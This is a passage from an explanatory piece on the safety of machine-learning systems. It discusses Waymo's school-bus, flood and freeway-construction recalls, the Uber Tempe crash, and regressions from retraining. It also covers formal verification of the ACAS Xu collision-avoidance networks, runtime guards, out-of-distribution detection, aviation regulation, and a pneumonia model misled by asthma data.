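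The fault was rare relative to how often the cars encountered school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, who said in January 2026 that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If this means at least 2,000 a week, and the figure was similar in the autumn, the 12 citations came from at least 18,000 encounters over nine weeks, or at most one in 1,500. The real failure rate must have been higher, since a citation requires a camera or a witness. But even at ten times that rate, the cars would have waited correctly more than 99% of the time, and testers would have needed about 450 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

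### Incidents that the recalled fault does not explain

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May. Waymo says the fault appeared only with the August release. If so, any case before that release had another cause.

Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta incident also differs from the one in its recall report. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a December 2025 news report, the company said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and the robotaxi could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. In that account the car lacked the relevant information, whereas in the recall report the cars began to respond correctly and then gave priority to something else. A human driver in the same driveway might not have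 seen the lights either. But children were stepping down from the bus, and the robotaxi drove past its crossing arm, a barrier that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking too close. Most drivers would have inferred from either the children or the arm that they had to wait.

Austin's school district counted 19 incidents between the start of the school year and late November 2025. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) reports that in one of them, the robotaxi moved off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The 19 incidents in Austin alone outnumber the 12 citations that Waymo attributes to the fault everywhere, but some incidents may not have led to citations.

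The district also told Waymo that at least five of the 19 had happened after the software update of 17 November. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a 24 November email from the director of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, already refers to the district's letter. Either five incidents happened within a week of the last car's update, or the district was counting from an earlier stage of the rollout, when some cars still had the old software. In the second case, those five would be weak evidence of whether the correction worked.

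### What happened after the correction

Peña told KSAT that the updates had made the robotaxis better than human drivers at dealing with school buses. Austin's district nevertheless asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused, saying it believed the software fixes were sufficient. By late January 2026, according to Blad, the district's count had risen to 23.

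One of these later incidents, on 12 January, was a quite different kind of failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. (The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate.) An empty robotaxi approaching a stopped bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Meanwhile, three vehicles passed the bus on the far side, and a fourth went by in the lane next to the robotaxi. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

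The recalled fault does not explain this incident, and more training examples might not have prevented it. The software stopped the car, detected its uncertainty and sent the right question to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. The weak point was the human check, because one worker's mistake was enough to release the car. A more cautious design might require a second opinion, or keep the car stopped until the bus's arms fold in, whatever the worker says. A month earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote staff and the criteria by which they or the car could decide to pass a stopped bus.

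Waymo was also still gathering data. In a statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said that it had worked with the district to collect data on various light patterns and conditions, and that performance had improved materially. This suggests that recognising the signals was part of the problem too, because engineers would not need recordings of light patterns to change the order of the cars' priorities.

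In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

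Without the total and the dates, it is hard to tell what "most" means. A rough calculation can assume that the incidents ran from mid-September 2025 to the end of March 2026 and that the cars met the same number of buses in every school week. That gives nine weeks before the correction was complete and about 15 school weeks after it. If the correction had made no difference, about 62% of the incidents would have come afterwards. A share of 51% would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by a little over a third, and a share of 80% would mean that it had more than doubled. If Waymo's cars met more buses each week as the service grew, the results are somewhat better for the company than these figures suggest. But even a fall of a little over a third is far from eliminating the behaviour, which was the purpose of the recall.

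If the record since March holds up, Waymo may have solved the problem. Even then, the fix that worked would have come more than three months after the supposed one, and the company had already told the public in December that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo dealt differently with a fault that sent its cars into floodwater. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into a creek, and it took four days to find, Traffic Technology Today reports. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This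 restriction was the interim remedy in a recall of 3,791 vehicles while engineers worked on a permanent one.

An advantage of restricting the operating domain is that it works even if nobody knows why the software drove into a flooded street, but it requires someone to predict where flooding will occur. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions had apparently been too narrow.

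NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records 13 cases in which Waymo robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until new software had improved the cars' awareness of closures. The fault returned on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

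A recall of 3,871 vehicles followed in June. The software remedy was still under development at the time, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the restriction as the interim measure. The remedy was ready within days. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed any car that might already be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

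On 5 November, three Waymo robotaxis entered an active construction zone on the US 101 freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the ban will last until the company shows that its corrections work. Waymo pointed out that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

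Waymo attributes its cars' earlier entries into freeway construction zones to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zones. If a car recognises the zone but ranks it too low, engineers can change the ranking, much as they did for school buses. If it doesn't recognise the zone, they need examples of closures, and road crews can arrange cones, signs and lorries in an enormous number of ways. The remedy tried to correct both problems. The fault returned after four months, so at least one part of the remedy was incomplete, but Waymo has not said which.

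School buses seem the easiest of the three hazards to avoid by restricting service, because schools publish their timetables months ahead and nobody can predict floods that early. Yet they were the only one for which Waymo declined to restrict service. The likely reason is lost business, since the hours that Austin's school district wanted free of robotaxis total more than eight a day and include both rush hours.

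### The design behind the Tempe crash

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is an older example of a failure that looks like a missing concept. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. According to the National Academies, the car's perception system kept changing its classification of her. The NTSB's 2019 final report explains why this was so damaging.

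The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop or at least slow down a great deal. But it was not designed to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. When it finally registered an emergency, it held off hard braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to catch such failures but was looking at a phone, and the NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause.

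The car lacked a concept of a pedestrian in the sense that it failed to recognise a person in an unfamiliar setting and to infer where she was going. But much of the failure came from decisions that engineers had made and could change, including the assumption about crosswalks, the discarded positions and the delay. More photographs of people with bicycles might have made the classification more stable, but they would not have changed those decisions. The crash therefore supports a narrower claim than Cummings makes about machine learning: a system can lack a concept because its designers left it out of the specification, whatever its networks can or cannot learn.

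### How retraining can introduce new errors

When a fault does lie in a learned component, correcting it can cause errors on other inputs, because a neural network uses the same parameters to process many different inputs. Engineers seldom have this problem with hand-written rules, since they can often change one rule without affecting the others.

Researchers call an example that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong a "negative flip". The opposite, an old error that the new version corrects, is a positive flip. The change in the error rate depends only on the difference between them:

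new error rate = old error rate − positive flip rate + negative flip rate

The traffic-sign recogniser misread 200 of its 10,000 test photographs. If its developers retrain it and it then misreads 150 of the same photographs, its error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The new rate would be the same whether retraining corrected 50 errors and caused none, or corrected 150 and caused 100 new ones. Some of those new errors could involve ordinary signs that the car had read correctly for years.

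Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Positive-Congruent Training*. When they replaced a standard image-recognition network with a larger one, the error rate on ImageNet fell from about 30% to about 25%. But the new network got about 4% of the test images wrong that the old one had got right, errors known as negative flips. It therefore had to correct nine or ten images in every hundred for a net gain of about five. The researchers reduced the number of negative flips by training the new network to stay close to the old one's output, with extra weight on the examples that the old one had classified correctly. Combining several networks also reduced the number, but neither method eliminated the flips.

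These rates come from a demanding test with a thousand categories, and the networks compared differed in size, which is a larger change than a routine update. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often an update to a robotaxi spoils correct behaviour. Whatever the rates, average error can fall even as a new version fails in some situations the old one handled correctly, so a lower average is poor evidence that the new version is safe wherever the old one was. Developers can keep a collection of situations that earlier versions handled correctly and require each new version to pass them all. This catches negative flips within the collection, but not the loss of a behaviour that nobody thought to test because it had never gone wrong.

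The school-bus fault looks like this last kind of negative flip, but in the behavior of the whole car. If Waymo's account is right, the old software kept the car waiting in situations where the new software let it proceed, and any tests the August release passed did not reveal the change. This holds whether or not the new prediction method was learned, because the same problem occurs in conventional software, where programmers call it a "regression".

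Another obstacle arises when a network relies on shortcuts, clues that may fail outside the training data. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when developers suppress one of several shortcuts available to a network. They built a set of car pictures that a network had to sort into city and country models by body shape. In 95% of the training pictures the background matched the type of car, and in 95% an additional object did, such as a traffic light for a city car or a cow for a country one. A network could therefore score well without relying much on the car's shape.

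Several established methods for removing shortcuts made the network less dependent on one of these clues but more dependent on the other. For example, when the background is no longer useful, the network can still easily lower its loss by relying on the cow. Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. Li and colleagues proposed a training method that handled several shortcuts at once, but it relied on image alterations designed around kinds of shortcut they already knew about.

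Suppose a network recognises school buses mainly by their yellow paint and fails on a white one. The developers add white buses to the training data, and the network comes to depend more on a particular pattern of flashing lights. It passes the new tests, then fails on a bus whose lights flash differently. Nothing that Waymo or the regulators have published shows that this happened, but the possibility is a reason, as with the leaf-covered signs, to test a retrained network on variations that played no part in the correction.

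### A missing concept or conflicting instructions

The recall report is good evidence that the school-bus fault was an ordinary software conflict. The cars slowed or stopped, so they were responding to the bus, but they moved off because one instruction overrode another. Engineers found the cause within weeks, described it in two paragraphs and reordered the priorities, without knowing whether the system had concepts. People who understand what a school bus is also pass them illegally. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the robotaxi, four of them before it did.

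The same report can also support the opposite view. A driver who understands that a bus has stopped to load children would not conclude that it needs the road cleared. Waymo's software put the bus in a category of vehicles that need room to move, even though the bus's signals meant that everyone should stay still, and acted on that classification. The software failed to infer what follows from a thing's presence and to recognize when an idea does not apply, which are two of the abilities we use to test for conceptual understanding. The car in San Antonio failed in a similar way when it detected dangerous water and slowed down but still drove into it.

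Both descriptions can be true of the same incident, because a missing inference has to show up somewhere in the software, and an engineer who finds it there will call it a bug. But they imply different results after a fix. Correcting the software should have ended the incidents if the trouble was one conflict between two instructions. If the system lacks a general grasp of why traffic stops for a school bus, each correction should remove one form of the failure, but others should still appear.

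Events since November 2025 fit the second expectation better, but they do not establish it. The incidents continued, and at least one was unrelated to the recalled conflict. Construction zones caused trouble again after a software remedy, much as Cummings's objection to fixing one condition at a time implies. But a large piece of conventional software can also contain many unrelated bugs, and nobody blames those on a lack of concepts. A person, not the software, made the mistake on 12 January. If Waymo's cars have gone without a citation since March, repeated correction may also have worked for school buses, whether or not the cars now have anything like the concept.

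NHTSA has asked what caused the incidents after the remedy, and the answer could narrow this down. If most of them share one overlooked mechanism, the case for an ordinary bug is much stronger, and there is more reason to rely on the next correction. If they have many causes, each involving a bus that looked or behaved a little differently from the last, a clean record on the buses met so far would be weak evidence of how the cars would handle an unfamiliar one. Keeping the cars off the road at school times, as Austin requested, would then look like the more dependable remedy.

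## Proving what a collision-avoidance network will do

Road tests and corrections deal with situations that have already come up. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. The proof does not require the system to understand anything. Researchers have tried it most thoroughly on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

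### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, or intruder (ρ); the angle to the intruder from the unmanned aircraft's heading (θ); the intruder's heading relative to the unmanned aircraft's (ψ); the speeds of the two aircraft; the time until they lose safe vertical separation (τ); and the previous advisory. It uses these to select one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

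The original logic involved no machine learning. Engineers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions and chance events, and a computer calculated a score for each advisory in each situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it held five scores for each of 120 million situations and needed more than 2 GB. A modern computer can easily store that much, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and the logic had to fit in less than about 120 MB to run on the older hardware already in use.

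The researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. Their training data was unusually complete because they could use every entry in the table instead of sampling real-world situations. One large network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs.

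The first 45 networks reproduced the table well on plots, but in simulation they allowed 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table. Julian and colleagues traced the problem to a sharp jump in the table's scores, which the networks could not reproduce, and to adjustments that the system makes to the scores after looking them up. After they changed the training to account for both, the rate fell to 1.45. Over 10 million simulated encounters, that is about 21 fewer near mid-air collisions than with the table, a difference that may well be due to chance. They added that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

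Engineers can also shrink the lookup table without a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing it as a graph of yes-or-no tests, which would leave no learned component to verify.

### How Reluplex proves a property

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a method for proving properties of these networks and wrote ten properties to test it on. One concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. In this version of the system the lowest score marks the best advisory, so the property is:

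if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. In words, the network must never select "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, and both are moving at roughly 650 mph or more.

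To prove this, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input inside those ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If an exhaustive search finds none, the property holds. The ranges contain infinitely many inputs, so the search has to check whole regions at once.

The structure of the networks makes this possible. Each hidden unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and passes the total, z, through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). This function has a bend in it, but it consists of two straight pieces:

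- active: z ≥ 0 and the output is z
- inactive: z ≤ 0 and the output is 0

If we knew which case applied to every unit, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could determine whether they have a solution. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand. Let the first compute a = max(0, x), let the second compute b = max(0, −x), and let the output be y = a + b. Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Looking at the units separately is not enough, because each can be as high as 1, which only shows that y is at most 2. So we split on the first unit:

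- If it is active, x is between 0 and 1. Then b = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If it is inactive, x is between −1 and 0. Then a = 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

This proves the property for every input in the range. One split settled both units, so we didn't have to check all four combinations. If the specification had instead required y ≥ 0.1, the search would have found the counterexample x = 0, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

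Reluplex gains most of its speed by delaying such splits. It starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, fixes these violations one at a time, and splits a unit only when repeated fixes fail. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

No method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input breaks a given property is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check (here, by running the network on it), but that finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a neural network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false statements, and asks whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one statement true in every clause. If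 q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The results for n clauses can add up to n only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra units keep the network's inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast way to verify every ReLU network would therefore be a fast way to solve every such puzzle, and nobody has found one. But this argument concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are much easier.

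### Which properties held

Katz and colleagues tested some properties on nearly all the networks and others on only one.

| Property | Networks tested | Proved | Broken | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores no higher than a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder dead ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
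| Intruder dead ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Four properties that each name the correct advisory for one region | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 35 failures on the second property were harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the fault lay in the property they had written. The failure in the last row was real, because it exposed an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

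Rounding errors could also make these proofs wrong. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because it is faster. The researchers monitored the errors and corrected for them, but acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee the results.

### Unsafe flights with verified advisories

The head-on property held for all 42 networks tested, but it offers little protection. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn would move the unmanned aircraft only about 22 feet sideways, and passing within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision will happen even if the network selects the advisory that the property requires.

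The property describes a single output for a single set of inputs, but safety depends on a sequence of outputs, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next set of inputs, for a minute or more. Closed-loop verification analyses the networks and the motion of the aircraft together. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

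They worked backwards from the near-collisions. They divided all the unsafe positions, speeds and headings into about 1.27 million small regions. For each region and each possible advisory, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the earlier states in which the network would have selected that advisory. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, the region was unreachable. If tracing back led to a state beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, they had found a complete flight from a normal start to a near-collision. They rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of states finite, then replayed each unsafe flight on the original system without rounding.

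The method usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range but could not get out of the way. In another, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of its path when the system turned it back. Without the system, this near-collision would not have happened. A third failure seems to have resulted from the way the angle θ is written. As the intruder passed directly behind, θ jumped from −π to π, two values for the same direction, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision.

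Low speed does not by itself excuse these failures. Even at the most extreme speeds the system allows, an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second has about 47 seconds before a head-on intruder arrives, enough time to fly roughly 4,700 feet. But Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their results do not show which faults arose in training and which came from the table. They also studied an early prototype, so the results do not apply directly to later versions of ACAS Xu.

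Random simulation missed high-speed near-collisions that the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, which produced an average of 17 near-collisions per batch. The unmanned aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of them, so an engineer could reasonably have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk. The backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second, and another at 964 when the altitude difference was changing.

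The same method also proved that when the unmanned aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no near-collision was possible at any of the one-second steps it checked. The proof took 32 minutes. It applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, so engineers who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. They would also have to accept a very narrow operating domain.

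### What verification tools can handle in 2026

Checking the networks on their own has become much easier. Katz and colleagues needed more than four and a half days of computing to prove their first property for 41 networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, used the same ten properties as one of their tests, applying the first four to all 45 networks. Three tools settled all 186 resulting problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. The best tools still split problems into cases as Reluplex did, but they use graphics processors to calculate bounds on what each layer can output, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

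Networks much larger than those in ACAS Xu, which have about 13,000 parameters each, remain difficult to verify. On image-recognition networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning tool settled 160 of 200 cases. The tool's developers had proposed this test and left out the cases that a simple method could prove. On another set of image networks, with cases chosen to include many hard ones, the tool settled 38 of 60.

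The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The dangerous error is a false claim that a property holds, which may go unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, as proof checkers already do in mathematics. It would also matter less then who wrote the tool. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, and its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

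### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Proof works well for ACAS Xu partly because sensors and conventional software turn radio or radar signals into distances, angles and speeds before the network runs. An engineer can then define "directly ahead" as a range of the angle θ and "too close" as a distance below 500 feet, and simple equations describe how the aircraft move. The engineers have built the concept of an intruder into the inputs and the specification, so the network does not need one. The proof does not help if the sensors miss the intruder.

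A camera supplies only the brightness of many thousands of pixels, and nobody can define a pedestrian or a stop sign in those terms. Such a definition would itself work as a detector, so there would be no need to train one.

Researchers usually prove only that the network's answer stays the same when a particular picture changes slightly. One competition test uses three networks that recognise traffic signs. For each network, the test's designers chose three photographs and asked whether changing every pixel by up to a fixed amount could alter the answer. They set five amounts, which made 45 cases. Such a proof would rule out some errors caused by noise or deliberate tampering, but it would not cover a branch across a stop sign, which changes many pixels by a large amount. The proof also applies only to those photographs. One of the three networks correctly identified 96% of German signs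 but only 82% of Chinese signs of the same types, and nobody could have predicted that drop from proofs about nine German photographs.

Even small physical changes can be hard to cover with a proof. Another test in the competition checks whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Training a network to be stable enough for such proofs can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a network that can tolerate changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each pixel. It classifies only 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove stability for 35%.

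A more ambitious approach uses a second neural network to supply the missing specification. In one competition test, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a verifier tries to prove that another network will estimate that distance correctly. The best tools settled 20 of 21 cases. An engineer can again specify the inputs in meaningful terms, as a range of distances, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If it never produces a lorry carrying a ladder, the proof does not apply to one. The generator also learned from examples, so the question of whether the training examples were representative now applies to it.

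### Guards and what they need to see

If engineers cannot prove that a learned component is correct, they can limit the damage it does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They say that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, so conventional safety engineering also relies on a nearly complete understanding of how a system works and what could go wrong. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because training produces the internal workings by experiment and nobody can follow them in detail. They therefore recommend treating the learned component as unreliable and surrounding it with guards, simpler components that check or override its output.

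They mean the engineers' understanding of the machine, so a guarded system could meet their standard even if its learned part had no concepts.

A guard for ACAS Xu could be very simple. If r is the intruder's position relative to the aircraft and w is its relative velocity, and both continue in a straight line, then:

time to closest approach: t = −(r · w) / |w|²

distance at that moment: d = |r + t w|

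If an intruder is 12,000 feet ahead and 300 feet to one side, and is closing at 1,000 feet per second parallel to the aircraft's course, it will pass 300 feet away in 12 seconds, so the guard would forbid "clear of conflict". Engineers can verify these few lines of arithmetic by conventional means. The prototype already contains something similar. Julian and colleagues found that the jump in the table's scores came from a rule that penalises ending an alert while the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. They removed the rule from the training data and applied it to the networks' output by formula.

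However, a guard can catch only the errors its specification covers. One that checked only for "clear of conflict" would have missed the failure in Bak and Tran's analysis in which the intruder approached from behind, because the network's mistake there was a turn. The guard would also have to project the effect of each turn and have a safe alternative to select.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that self-driving cars pose a harder problem. A guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to locate them, which normally requires machine learning. The two suggest several layers of protection, in which a guard that uses learned perception has a simpler or different guard of its own, and so on down to components that engineers can verify conventionally. The weakness is again that the layers may not fail independently, since two networks trained on similar roads may miss the same person.

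Giving the guard a simpler task can reduce the dependence on learning. A guard that braked for any solid object in the car's path would not have needed to classify the woman whom the Uber car hit in Tempe. But it would also brake for some harmless objects, and Uber's engineers had delayed hard braking to avoid such false alarms. Concepts such as "pedestrian" and "plastic bag" let a driver avoid both false alarms and missed hazards, so a guard without them will produce more of one or the other.

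Bloomfield and Rushby also describe failures in which every component works as specified, as seems to have happened with Waymo's school-bus fault. A guard can prevent such a failure only if someone has anticipated the outcome, though they need not have anticipated how it would come about.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another kind of guard detects inputs unlike the training data and hands control to a person or a simpler system. The network's own confidence, though the most obvious signal, is unreliable because it can rise as inputs become less like the training data. Suppose the two-unit network's output y is the score for one category, a second category always scores 0, and the probability of the first category is 1 / (1 + e^(−y)). If all the training inputs were between −1 and 1, the network's confidence on them could not have exceeded 73%. For an input of 10, its confidence is 99.995%.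 Larger ReLU networks can behave in the same way, because far from the training data their scores usually keep growing in a straight line.

Better detectors exist, but they have limits too. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant set detectors to accept 95% of familiar pictures. A detector using only the network's confidence also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar pictures, while their improved method accepted 4.3%. The improved detector still rejected one familiar picture in 20. With a camera taking ten pictures a second, that would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, unless engineers combined several pictures or accepted more unfamiliar ones.

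The more basic limit is that researchers have to choose the unfamiliar test pictures. In this experiment they came from a different collection of photographs, and a detector that flags those as unfamiliar may still fail to flag a picture of a familiar street with one unfamiliar and dangerous thing in it.

### What aviation regulators require

Aviation authorities have so far focused on how machine-learning systems are developed and on restricting their use. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them to comment until February 2026. The specifications focus on systems that assist or work alongside people, and leave more autonomous ones for later. EASA's "learning assurance" process requires developers to define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and justify their claims about how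 the trained system will perform on new inputs.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set out a similarly gradual approach in a roadmap published in July 2024. The roadmap favours gaining experience in lower-risk uses first. It distinguishes systems whose parameters are fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service, which are harder to assure because they can change after engineers have tested them. It also warns against describing AI as a person, since responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it. Neither authority makes conceptual understanding a condition of approval.

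Proof fits this approach best where the inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed a test to the 2026 competition using three networks that estimate from sensor readings how much longer a mechanical part will last. The properties to be proved require the estimate to stay within a stated range when the readings do, to remain stable under small changes, or to move in the right direction when a reading moves. Seven tools settled all 62 cases.

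## Chest X-ray models that read the wrong clues

A model can have clearly defined inputs, score well on held-out data and still be dangerous to use. In the mid-1990s, a large American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers judged them too risky to try on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

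### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk of death

Another method in the comparison produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the data because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

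Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, but 20% would die if sent home with antibiotics. Nearly all of them went to intensive care, so the hospital's records show a death rate of about 5%. A model fitted to those records predicts 5%, and it is also right about held-out patients, because they received the same treatment. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it sends home the patients with asthma, and 20% of them die. The distribution shift comes from relying on the model, since the patients and the hospital are the same as before.

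The same model can therefore be good for one purpose and bad for another. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers it suitable for a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care. But he says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

The researchers knew how to remove the asthma error from the neural networks, but they decided against using the networks because they could not interpret them well enough to tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method that made the same mistake about asthma, because they could correct it by changing a single weight.

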